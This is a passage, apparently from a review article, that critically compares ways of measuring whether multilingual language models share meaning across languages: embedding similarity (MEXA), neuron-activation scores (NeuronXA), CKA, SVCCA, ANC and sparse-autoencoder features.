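| Gemma 3 12B instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
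| Ministral 3 14B base | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Retrieval is usually the better predictor, and its correlation varies less with the pooling method. In Qwen3, changing the pooling moves raw cosine's correlation by more than 0.3 and retrieval's by less than 0.1. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, however, raw cosine is the better predictor with weighted-mean pooling, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.69 for retrieval. This may be because Gemma 3 matches nearly every sentence correctly in many languages, which would leave retrieval scores bunched near the maximum, with little variation to correlate.

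The score also depends on the layer. Most scores are low in the first layers, rise in the middle and fall again near the output. Kargaran and colleagues found the rise from the early layers in Llama 1 and Llama 3.1. Holmström and colleagues found the full pattern in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models. Park and colleagues found that English and Korean grow more similar in the middle layers.

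The architecture suggests why translations would have the most similar hidden states in the middle layers. In the first layers, a hidden state still largely reflects its own token, and Swahili and English share few tokens. In the last layers, it has to assign a high probability to the next token in the right language, so translations need different vectors. In the middle layers, the model has combined the tokens into something closer to a meaning and doesn't yet have to predict particular words.

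A score averaged over all layers is higher for models that mix languages across many layers, while a best-layer score is higher for models that mix them thoroughly in one. Neither is right in general. For Belebele, Kargaran and colleagues got a slightly higher correlation from the best layer than from the mean of layers (0.91 against 0.90). On the translated ARC questions, which are harder, the mean gave the higher correlation (0.94 against 0.89). They attribute this to the difficulty of the tests. Averaging over layers puts many poorly covered languages near zero, which is too low for an easy test, while the best layer scores them too high for a hard one.

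Researchers can also choose layers after seeing the results. Park and colleagues summarise their scores over layers 12 to 24 of a 36-layer model, partly because their method had its largest lead over the alternatives there. They publish the curves for every layer, so readers can check whether the lead holds at other layers.

### The choice of sentences

Memorised Bible verses probably distort last-token vectors most in English. A Swahili version that the model has rarely seen would not cause this distortion, so the two vectors could differ even if the model understands both. Averaging over tokens reduces the problem because a single distorted vector then has less influence.

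Averaging doesn't remove every difference between the test sets. With MEXA's default settings, Mistral 0.3 scored well above Llama 2 on FLORES, consistent with its better Belebele results outside English. On the Bible, both scored 0.12, so using the Bible alone would have made the models look equal. Memorisation is one possible explanation, but the two sets also cover somewhat different languages.

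Models may now have memorised parts of FLORES too. Al Ali and colleagues scored translations by how much more likely the source sentence made them, and compared those scores with a standard measure of overlap with a human translation. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, the correlation was 0.79 on BOUQuET but only 0.26 on FLORES. They suggest that FLORES text in the model's training data may be the cause.

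Tatoeba's short everyday sentences can have the opposite effect and make a model look worse than it is. A retrieval test accepts only one English sentence as correct, so if the pool contains both "He is asleep" and "He's sleeping", a model can pick a good translation and still be marked wrong. Longer sentences about particular people and events, like those in FLORES, are less likely to have near-duplicates. Reading the errors and counting the acceptable translations among them shows how much this lowers a Tatoeba score.

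### Reading and writing

Even if a researcher uses a relative score, sensible pooling, several layers and fresh sentences, the test still only examines the model's vectors for finished sentences, without requiring the model to produce any text.

To answer a question in Swahili, a model has to understand it, work out the answer, choose to reply in Swahili and find the Swahili words. An embedding score gives evidence about the first step and perhaps part of the second. The last two steps depend heavily on the late layers, where a model that writes good Swahili should have different vectors for Swahili and English. A score taken from the best-scoring layer usually ignores the late layers, and a score averaged over layers penalizes the model for that difference.

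In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model finds the right answer but fails to write it. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama 3.1 8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, and used the logit lens to decode words from the later layers. They counted a word as solved if any layer before the last produced a correct translation in any language except the source. They then measured the share of failed translations in which the model had already solved the word.

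That share was above half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. For Spanish into Marathi, it was 91% in Llama. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, tested on four pairs, solved about as many words as the small model but wrote more of them correctly, and its share was lower but still high.

Aya correctly translated an average of 85% of words from Spanish but only 25% from Telugu, whatever the target language. The low Telugu score reflects a failure to read the input, which a test of input similarity has a reasonable chance of detecting. The same test on Spanish couldn't detect that the model can't write Marathi.

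The 65% and 78% are probably too high because, with several layers and dozens of languages to search, a model has many chances to be marked as having solved a word but only one chance to write it. Solving a word also isn't cleanly separate from writing it, since Aya solved 33 percentage points more words from Spanish when the target was English than when it was Amharic. Bafna and colleagues tested only single-word translation and didn't compute embedding scores for their languages. Their results support the argument by showing that models can reach an answer they can't write, but they don't include an example of a language with a high embedding score and poor writing.

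In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine reasoning models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, and separately told them which of the two languages to reason in. Changing the language of the dilemma moved the models' verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while changing the language of the written reasoning moved them by 7.2. Comparing the embeddings of the English and Chinese dilemmas could at best help explain the smaller shift. However, the instruction about which language to reason in might have changed more than the language, since it included wording such as telling the model it was a native Chinese speaker.

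Al Ali and colleagues found that alignment with English also tracks translation quality across languages. This is some evidence against the argument, and it makes it hard to call embedding scores useless for judging generation. But models tend to both read and write well in languages with plenty of training text, so the two abilities could rise together without one causing the other. A better test would compare languages with similar amounts of training text to see whether models write better in the more closely aligned ones. The evidence would be stronger still if an experiment raised input similarity without changing the late layers and the model's writing improved.

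### What a better formula can fix

Relative scoring corrects most of the distortion caused by crowding. Ranking, rescaling against a baseline and centring all stop a model from scoring well merely because its vectors point in much the same direction, although hubs can still affect rankings and a few dominant directions can remain after centring. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing any alignment score with the average cosine of random pairs and the number of directions that account for most of the variation, so that readers can judge how much crowding there was to correct.

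Every similarity score, relative or not, depends on the pooling method, layer and test sentences. No formula determines the right choices, but researchers can reduce the problem by making these choices before comparing models, keeping them fixed, and checking that the ranking holds on a second test set and with another reasonable pooling method. Similarity scores measure how a model represents text it reads, so no choice of sentences, layer or formula can make them show whether it can use a shared meaning when it writes in Swahili. Testing that requires examining the Swahili it writes.

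## Do neuron activations measure shared meaning better?

In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed NeuronXA, a score that keeps MEXA's ranking test but uses the activity of the feedforward neurons instead of the hidden states. They argue that crowding makes embeddings unreliable, especially for languages with little training text, and cite earlier studies that found neurons responding to particular facts, positions or grammatical patterns. If the same neurons respond to "What is the main religion in Thailand?" and to its Swahili translation, the model may be handling the two questions in the same way.

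### From activations to a score

Most recent models use gated feedforward layers, which compute each neuron's activation from two projections of the incoming hidden state x:

a(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁) ⊙ (W₂x + b₂).

The model learns the matrices W and the vectors b during training. The function σ returns values near zero for strongly negative inputs, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first factor is the gate. If a neuron's gate is 2.0 and its other projection is −0.5, its activation is −1.0, and the layer adds −1.0 times that neuron's output vector to the hidden state.

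NeuronXA has two versions. NASCA records only whether each neuron's activation is above zero (1) or not (0), while NAVCA records the activation's absolute size.

It is unclear which value determines whether a neuron is "on". Huang and colleagues define a neuron's activation as the product of the two factors, but their formula for the on/off test contains only one projection. The neuron in the example above would be on if the test used the gate's output (2.0) and off if it used the product (−1.0). *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) also applies the zero threshold to a formula with one projection. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* uses the product, because a neuron with a large gate output can still contribute very little if its other factor is small. Anyone reimplementing NASCA has to choose between the two values, and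 the choice could change the scores.

Each token has its own list of ones and zeros, which NeuronXA combines using the position-weighted mean. In a four-token sentence, a neuron that is on for the second and fourth tokens gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The sentence vector therefore contains a share between 0 and 1 for each neuron in the layer.

The remaining steps, including the average over layers, are the same as in MEXA's default version. Huang and colleagues used 100 sentence pairs from FLORES for each language.

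Like sentence-embedding similarity, NeuronXA pools each sentence into one vector and compares vectors by cosine. Some neurons are active for almost any text, which makes unrelated sentences look alike, just as a shared component does in hidden states. The ranking removes most of this effect, as it does for embeddings.

The new vector could help in two ways. First, each entry is at most 1, so no single neuron can dominate the cosine. Hidden states have no such limit, and at some layers a couple of directions account for nearly all their variation. Second, shares can't cancel when averaged over tokens. A hidden-state coordinate that is +3 for one token and −3 for the next averages to zero, but a neuron that is on for half the tokens gets a share of about a half. Bandarkar and colleagues make a similar argument for averaging the routers' choices in mixture-of-experts models, since the average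 can be read as how much the sentence used each expert.

NeuronXA doesn't test the model's mechanism, though neurons may sound closer to it than embeddings do. A neuron that responds to digits, for example, would be on for "2004" in both the Swahili and English versions of a sentence. It would help match them but have nothing to do with the rest of their meaning. A neuron can also be on in both languages without affecting the answer in either.

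### An earlier neuron score

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, had already compared sentences by their neurons, alongside a search for neurons that matter to only one language. They ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and Llama 2. For each verse they averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens, with equal weights, and joined the averages from all layers into one long vector. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, that vector has about 490,000 entries. Their score, SADS, is

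SADS = (mean cosine between translations) − (mean cosine between verses that differ in both language and meaning).

Translations had more similar activations than unrelated verses did, even for Chinese and Arabic, whose scripts share no tokens with the other languages. The gap was widest in the middle layers and grew as BLOOM trained. Bigger models had a larger gap and were more accurate on a test where the model reads a story in one language and chooses its ending in English.

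Like any difference between cosine similarities, SADS depends on how similar the vectors are to one another overall. If BLOOM's activations became less similar overall during training, SADS could rise even if the model got no better at matching meanings. NeuronXA avoids this problem by considering only which sentence is nearest. Another risk is that the model memorised the Bible verses.

### Finding translations

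Huang and colleagues first tested whether on/off vectors match translations better than embeddings do. They used Llama 3.1 8B and took the maximum over its layers. They split the languages in each test set into a well-covered group ("common" below) and the rest. The figures are the percentages of sentences matched correctly from English to the other language, in the reverse direction, and in both directions at once.

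| Test set and languages | Vectors | From English | To English | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLORES, 68 common | Embeddings | 90.12 | 88.60 | 83.78 |
| FLORES, 68 common | Neurons | 93.10 | 89.82 | 87.07 |
| FLORES, 135 others | Embeddings | 50.71 | 47.74 | 40.95 |
| FLORES, 135 others | Neurons | 50.49 | 46.95 | 42.20 |
| Tatoeba, 36 common | Embeddings | 23.93 | 54.66 | 16.86 |
| Tatoeba, 36 common | Neurons | 67.77 | 65.05 | 57.78 |
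| Tatoeba, 76 others | Embeddings | 13.28 | 41.95 | 10.12 |
| Tatoeba, 76 others | Neurons | 42.12 | 38.60 | 32.47 |

The largest gain is on Tatoeba's common languages, where two-way accuracy rises from 16.86% with embeddings to 57.78% with neuron vectors. Most of the gain comes from matching English sentences to foreign ones. The embeddings found the right English sentence for 54.66% of foreign sentences but the right foreign sentence for only 23.93% of English ones, and two-way accuracy can't be higher than accuracy in the weaker direction. The neuron vectors do about equally well in both directions.

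Huang and colleagues attribute the embeddings' asymmetry to English's richer representations, which help when the search is for an English sentence. They also say that Tatoeba's sentences are less varied than FLORES's, which makes retrieval harder. Near-duplicates can't be the main reason for a score of 16.86%, because the neuron vectors were tested on the same sentences. A few of the foreign sentences may be hubs that are wrongly matched to many English sentences. Tatoeba's sentences are also short, so one token with an extreme hidden state would strongly affect the average. The retrieval figures alone can't distinguish these explanations. Lin and colleagues' gain on Tatoeba from removing language-related directions suggests that cosine similarity often misses information that the hidden states contain.

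FLORES gives much less support to the claim that neurons help the languages with the least training text. On the 135 less common languages, two-way accuracy rises by only 1.25 points with neuron vectors, and embeddings score slightly higher in each single direction. Neuron vectors can still score higher on the two-way test because their correct matches in the two directions fall on the same sentences more often. If crowding did the most damage in these languages, as Huang and colleagues argue, the gain on FLORES should have been larger there than in the common languages, but it was smaller.

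They repeated the FLORES test with French, Italian and German in place of English. For German, two-way accuracy rose from 79.48% with embeddings to 87.01% with neuron vectors in the common languages, and from 40.05% to 42.48% in the others. With these three languages, neuron vectors were also more accurate in each single direction, so the cases where they were slightly less accurate than embeddings all involve English.

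NASCA can also compare two languages without involving English. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.84 for Italian and French, 0.73 for English and German, 0.53 for Kazakh and Tatar, and 0.29 for French and Punjabi. Italian and French are closely related, as are Kazakh and Tatar. Related languages often share words or parts of words, and a shared token starts with the same vector, so it will tend to activate the same early neurons. Holmström and colleagues found that all four of the sharing measures they studied, which didn't include NeuronXA, correlated with how much vocabulary languages share in the model's token list (about 0.33 to 0.41). Some of NASCA's score for related languages may therefore reflect shared spelling.

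### Where the lead over MEXA comes from

Huang and colleagues' main claim is that NeuronXA predicts how well a model works in languages other than English. They tested nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As in the MEXA study, they computed the Pearson correlation across languages between a model's alignment with English and its accuracy. The benchmarks were Belebele and the translated versions of ARC and MMLU.

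They also used two transfer tests. In XNLI, a model must identify how the meanings of two sentences are related. They trained each model further on this task in one language and tested it in others. BMLAMA-53 tests whether a model's factual knowledge carries over between languages.

With NASCA and the position-weighted mean, the correlation averaged 0.9556 on the three benchmarks and 0.8514 on the two transfer tests. (Huang and colleagues' conference abstract gives 0.8524 for transfer, but their tables average to 0.8514.) MEXA with the same pooling averaged 0.895 and 0.792. Huang and colleagues chose NASCA and the weighted mean as the default after comparing the options on these same tests, so NASCA's averages are probably a little too high.

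The average combines two groups of models with different results. MEXA does about as well as NASCA in Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral 0.3 and OLMo 2. It does much worse in Llama 2, GLM 4 and the two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table gives the average published correlation for each group, with position-weighted pooling throughout.

| Test | MEXA, first five models | NASCA, first five models | MEXA, other four | NASCA, other four |
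| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MMLU | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Belebele | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| XNLI | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| BMLAMA-53 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the first five models, the lead on every test except BMLAMA-53 is 0.01 or less. The translated ARC covers only 31 languages, and a correlation of 0.95 across 31 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.90 to 0.98. Two scores computed on the same languages can be compared more precisely than that interval implies, but a lead of 0.01 is still weak evidence.

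NASCA works well on the other four models, but MEXA's poor results there depend partly on pooling. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, MEXA's correlation with Belebele is 0.61 with the weighted mean and 0.86 with the plain mean. The next table gives the average correlation over all nine models under both kinds of pooling.

| Test | MEXA, weighted | MEXA, plain mean | NASCA, weighted | NASCA, plain mean |
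| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MMLU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Belebele | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| XNLI | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| BMLAMA-53 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

With plain-mean pooling, NASCA and MEXA are about level on all five tests. When each uses its better pooling method, they tie on ARC and nearly tie on MMLU, but NASCA leads modestly on Belebele and clearly on XNLI. Those two leads are the best evidence that neuron vectors add something.

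The plain-mean results also count against the idea that cancellation explains NASCA's advantage. Positive and negative values cancel in a plain mean as much as in a weighted one, yet the plain mean helped MEXA on four of the five tests. The limit on each neuron's influence is a better candidate, since it would matter most in models whose hidden states have a few dominant directions. Nobody has tested whether Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4 have such directions at the layers where MEXA fails. Huang and colleagues also averaged over layers, while Al Ali and colleagues scored each model by its best layer and found no collapse in Qwen3 14B with weighted pooling. Qwen3 14B is a later model, but scoring MEXA by its best layer might have narrowed the gap in Qwen 2.5 too.

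NASCA also depends on pooling. For Llama 2 on Belebele, its correlation was 0.97 using the weighted mean and 0.76 using the plain mean, compared with 0.85 for MEXA using the plain mean. NASCA is much less sensitive to the choice between a weighted mean and the last token. Its average correlation across nine models on Belebele was 0.96 with either method, while MEXA's fell to 0.68 with the last token.

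The last-token results strongly affect the benchmark averages that Huang and colleagues report in the text, 0.8725 for MEXA and 0.9489 for NASCA. These averages combine all three pooling methods, including last-token MEXA, which averaged only 0.78. In Kargaran and colleagues' own study, last-token MEXA averaged 0.93 on FLORES. The two studies share only some of their models, but both include Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 0.80 in Huang and colleagues' study. Differences in implementation may have weakened the MEXA baseline.

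Replacing the FLORES sentences with Tatoeba ones gave a similar pattern in six models. NASCA's correlation with Belebele was higher than MEXA's with weighted pooling (0.87 versus 0.63) and about the same with plain-mean pooling (0.84 versus 0.85). NASCA's best result was lower than its 0.96 average for the same models with FLORES, so the neuron score also depends on which sentences it uses.

### The translation experiment

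The tests above mostly require the model to understand text or choose an answer, so Huang and colleagues added an experiment on writing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million English-Icelandic sentence pairs. At each step, they measured the alignment between the two languages from the on/off vectors and rated the model's translations with COMET and CometKiwi, two automatic measures of translation quality. Alignment correlated with COMET at 0.9635 and with CometKiwi at 0.9286.

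These correlations are high, but the alignment score and COMET are both likely to rise when a model trains on translation, so the number of training steps might have predicted COMET almost as well. Results from one language pair in one model also can't show whether the alignment score would identify the languages a model translates badly.

A stronger test would check whether the steps between checkpoints that most improved alignment also most improved translation quality. Another would fine-tune several models for the same number of steps on different data and check whether those with higher alignment translate better. The experiment shows that translation training makes neuron activity in the two languages more alike, but without such tests it gives little evidence that the alignment score predicts how well a model writes.

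### CKA, SVCCA and ANC

Huang and colleagues also compared NeuronXA with three older measures that don't rely on finding each sentence's nearest neighbour. All three use a set of parallel sentences and subtract each language's average vector, which removes the shared component that causes much of the crowding.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the pattern of similarities within each language. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let K_ij be the dot product of English sentences i and j after centring, and let L_ij be the same for their Swahili translations. Then

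CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all i and j. This is the cosine between the two tables, each written out as one long list. It is high when sentences that resemble each other in English also do so in Swahili.

CKA never compares an English vector with a Swahili one, so it can't detect whether the two languages use the same coordinates. In this made-up example with four sentences, the Swahili vectors are the English vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

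| Sentence | English vector | Swahili vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The dot products between the English vectors match those between the Swahili vectors, so CKA is 1. But each English vector is at right angles to the vector of its translation, and the Swahili vector nearest to English sentence 1 is that of sentence 4. MEXA is therefore 0. A classifier trained on the English vectors would also fail on the Swahili ones, so CKA can be 1 even with no transfer.

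*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) also warns that the standard CKA formula can give high values for unrelated data when each vector has many more entries than there are examples. For random vectors with 4,096 independent entries and 100 sentences, the formula gives about 4,096 / (4,096 + 100), or 0.98. Real hidden states vary in far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still pushes the scores for all languages towards the same value.

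*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a corrected formula for CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gets nearly the same result by comparing each score with what shuffled data would give. Neither correction makes CKA exact, because *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator can remove the bias completely in every case. Huang and colleagues used 100 sentences and mention no correction, which may partly explain why CKA did so badly in their tests.

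SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first keeps the directions with the most variation in each language. It then finds combinations of those directions that rise and fall together across the two languages, and averages their correlations. Like CKA, it ignores rotation, but it also ignores any stretching or mixing of the directions it keeps. It discards any information in the low-variation directions, which in some models includes which language a sentence is in. With few sentences, SVCCA can also give high scores even when the languages share little meaning. If it keeps 50 directions in each language and there are 100 sentences, at least one pair of combinations must correlate perfectly, whatever the data.

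Average neuron-wise correlation, or ANC, comes from Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*. Here a "neuron" is one coordinate of a hidden state, and not a unit of the feedforward layer. ANC takes a coordinate's values over all the English sentences and its values over all the translations, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It then averages the absolute correlations over all d coordinates:

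ANC = (1/d) Σ |corr(xₖ, yₖ)|,

where xₖ and yₖ are the two lists for coordinate k. In the rotated example ANC is 0, because neither coordinate's English values correlate with its Swahili ones. That is the right answer for predicting transfer, since a classifier trained on English expects each coordinate to mean the same thing in both languages.

Del and Fishel proposed ANC after finding a case where CKA failed. They trained three versions of an encoder on the same sentences in English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian, changing only where the network normalises its vectors. After further training on English XNLI, all three scored about the same in French (72%) and Bulgarian (70% to 72%). But in one version, CKA between English and the other languages dropped to almost zero from the middle layer onwards. The vectors at those layers were still clearly related across languages, because for more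 than half of the English sentences they could be used to find the right French translation among 10,000 candidates. A second training run gave the same result. ANC stayed high in those layers. SVCCA also gave reasonable values, which suggests that CKA failed because it gives extra weight to the directions with the most variation.

ANC has weaknesses too. Each correlation ignores averages and scale, so a model can keep its languages in separate regions and still score 1. ANC also counts every coordinate equally, however little it varies. And because ANC uses absolute values, it would be 1 even if every Swahili vector were the exact opposite of its English translation, which would make the cosine −1. Del and Fishel reason that the next layer could reverse the sign with a negative weight. But that layer applies the same weights to both languages, so a weight that corrected the Swahili value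 would reverse the English one.

Taking absolute values also makes ANC positive for unrelated data. With 100 random pairs, it averages about 0.08. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula without the absolute value, so ANC figures from different papers may not be comparable. It reports high ANC between well-resourced languages in Aya Expanse, a multilingual decoder-only model, and lower ANC for pairs that include a language with little training text.

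### How the measures compare

The next table gives average correlations for the seven models on which Huang and colleagues compared all six measures. The benchmarks column averages ARC, MMLU and Belebele.

| Score | Benchmarks | XNLI | BMLAMA-53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.760 | 0.662 | 0.699 |
| SVCCA | 0.925 | 0.869 | 0.813 |
| ANC | 0.931 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| MEXA | 0.909 | 0.856 | 0.756 |
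| NASCA | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.776 |
| NAVCA | 0.943 | 0.902 | 0.816 |

NASCA and ANC nearly tie on overall transfer (the average of the last two columns), at 0.8597 and 0.8537, because NASCA is well ahead on XNLI while ANC is the best of all six on BMLAMA-53. Llama 3.1's results for CKA, SVCCA and ANC are identical to four decimal places on the two transfer tests, which is probably a copying error. Without that model, NASCA's lead over ANC is a little larger, at 0.869 to 0.852.

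ANC is therefore a serious alternative that needs only hidden states, and it best predicted Belebele accuracy for four of the six models in Al Ali and colleagues' comparison. It is less convincing for comparing models. Across 21 models, Holmström and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between ANC and cross-lingual transfer, but the correlation was no longer significant within model families. CKA barely distinguished the models, with scores of 0.58 for the mostly English OPT-6.7B and 0.63 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.35 and 0.66 for ANC.

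No independent team appears to have published a replication of NeuronXA by December 2026. Al Ali and colleagues' 27 score variants all use hidden states or the token list rather than feedforward neurons, and Holmström and colleagues' four measures don't use those neurons either. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues' finding that similar activations are associated with better transfer, but argues from its own experiments that transfer depends on keeping the languages' clusters apart. It also describes earlier attempts to change neurons directly as having mixed results. A replication would be most informative if it tested models where weighted MEXA fails, such as Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4, used the best pooling method for each score, and included ANC for comparison.

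## Do the same internal features respond in several languages?

A neuron that fires for both an English question and its Swahili translation may not be responding to their shared meaning, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Some researchers therefore split a model's activity into parts that each respond to one recognisable thing, and count how many of those parts respond in more than one language.

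### Clusters of words

Clustering was an early way to find features shared across languages. In *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) studied two encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, and mT5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. They ran parallel text through each model, collected the word vectors at one layer, and used the K-means algorithm to sort them into 600 groups of near neighbours, one of which contained the names of colours. They treated each group as a concept and defined two measures of how much languages share these concepts.

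CALIGN uses clusters built separately for each language. A German cluster counts as aligned if at least 80% of its words have a translation in a single English cluster, according to a dictionary built from the parallel text. CALIGN is the percentage of clusters that are aligned. Two aligned clusters can be far apart in the model's vector space, so CALIGN, like CKA, tests whether the languages are organised alike, not whether they use the same coordinates.

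COLAP clusters words from different languages together and counts the clusters in which two or more languages each supply at least 30% of the words. This tests whether words from different languages lie close together, but not whether they mean the same thing. For example, one cluster that passed was a group of German and English words containing "olog".

German–English CALIGN reached 42% in an mBERT fine-tuned to recognise names. In mT5 before fine-tuning, it reached about 20% in the encoder and stayed below 3% in the decoder. In the same decoder, COLAP peaked at about 80% for French with English and 25% for Arabic with English, which suggests that shared spelling accounts for much of the overlap. After the researchers trained mT5 to translate, fewer than 5% of clusters overlapped in the decoder's last layers. This fits the later finding that models separate languages near the output.

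Clustering is limited for this purpose because k-means puts each word in exactly one group, while the hidden state for "Buddhism" may encode that the word is a noun, that it names a religion and that the text is in English.

### How researchers find and label a feature

A sparse autoencoder allows one vector to contain several things at once. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a small selection of directions:

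z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The autoencoder learns to make x̂ close to x while using few features, and nobody specifies what the features should represent.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used public autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. The feedforward step in each of the model's 16 layers outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers. Each layer's autoencoder has 131,072 features, at most 32 of which can be active for any token. The 16 autoencoders have about 2.1 million features in total.

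There are too many features to read by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. Andrylie and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the 40 passages on which a feature fired most strongly and asked it to explain the feature. A model then used the explanation to predict whether the feature would fire on other texts. For the features they labelled, the median accuracy was 75% for whole sentences and 76% for highlighted words, compared with 50% for random guessing.

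One common way to judge whether languages share features is to compare the features active on a sentence with those active on its translation, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose "What is the main religion in Thailand?" activates 12 features, the Swahili version activates 14, and 8 are active in both. The two sets contain 12 + 14 − 8 = 18 different features, so the index is 8/18, or 0.44. An unrelated Swahili sentence that also activates 14 features, 3 of them in common with the English, scores 3/23, or 0.13. Some features, like some neurons, fire on almost any sentence, so the score for a translation should be compared with the score for an unrelated sentence.

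The second way looks at how often each feature fires in each language. Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues devised in 2024 for neurons, starts from pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which the unit is active. Dividing each pₖ by their sum gives proportions p′ₖ, and

LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ.

With four languages, a unit that fires only in Swahili scores 0, and one that fires equally often in all four scores ln 4, or 1.39. Units with low scores are language-specific.

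A high LAPE is weaker evidence of shared meaning than a high overlap between translations. A feature that fired on "religion" in English and on words about football in Swahili would have the same LAPE as one that fired on "religion" in both, provided the two features fired at the same rates in each language. LAPE doesn't need parallel text, but it doesn't measure what a feature responds to.

### The 503 shared features

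Andrylie and colleagues adapted LAPE to autoencoder features and applied it to 15 languages. They kept only features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. They assigned each feature to every language in which it fired at least half as often as in its top language. This produced 540 features specific to one language and 503 shared by two or more.

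Nearly half of the very frequent features, those that passed the 10% filter, were shared. This is a fairer comparison than 503 out of two million, because features that failed the filter may also respond in several languages. If at most 32 of 131,072 features can be active at once, the average feature fires on at most one token in 4,096. The 10% rule requires about 400 times that rate, so it would exclude any feature for Buddhism, even one that responded in many languages.

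Features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, and those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. Related languages shared more features, with high overlap among the Romance languages and between Russian and Bulgarian. English overlapped most with German.

The researchers then suppressed the features shared by all 15 languages by subtracting a multiple of each feature's direction at every token. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. At the strongest setting, perplexity rose in every language, by about 10% in English and French and about 26% in Bulgarian and Turkish. Suppressing the features specific to one language raised perplexity mostly in that language.

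We would expect this if all the languages rely on the shared features. But strengthening the same features also raised perplexity in every language, by 12% in English and up to 34% in Korean. Any large disturbance to features that are nearly always active might raise perplexity. A better test would also suppress randomly chosen features that are active equally often.

### Grammar and opposites

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B use the same features across languages for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. For each concept in each of up to 23 languages, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the hidden states at layer 16. They then estimated which 32 autoencoder features most influenced each probe and compared these lists across languages.

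The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which for two languages would mean that they share about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. As a rough baseline, the shared features for two different concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average. The overlap between masculine gender and singular number was 40.6%, perhaps because many languages mark both with a single ending.

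Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop. These results show what a probe can read from the hidden states, but not whether the model itself uses those features when it writes. The researchers tested that separately by changing features during translation.

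*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the features that contribute to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This tool is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the model's feedforward steps. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, traced which features led to each answer, and discarded the minor ones.

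Of the 27 features grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the influential features in all three. So a feature can be active in a language without contributing much to the answer. The tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are the successes.

They also ran a broader test on paragraphs with French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph and computed the Jaccard index between translations, with unrelated paragraphs as the baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion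 of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger models apparently share more, although this test compared only two models.

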